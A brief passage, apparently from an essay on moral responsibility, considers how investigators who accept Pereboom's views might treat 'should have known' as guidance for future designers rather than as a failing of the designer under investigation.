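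Investigators who agreed with Pereboom could still question the same people and order the same changes. However, they might have to treat "should have known" as a recommendation to future designers rather than a demand that the designer under investigation failed to meet.
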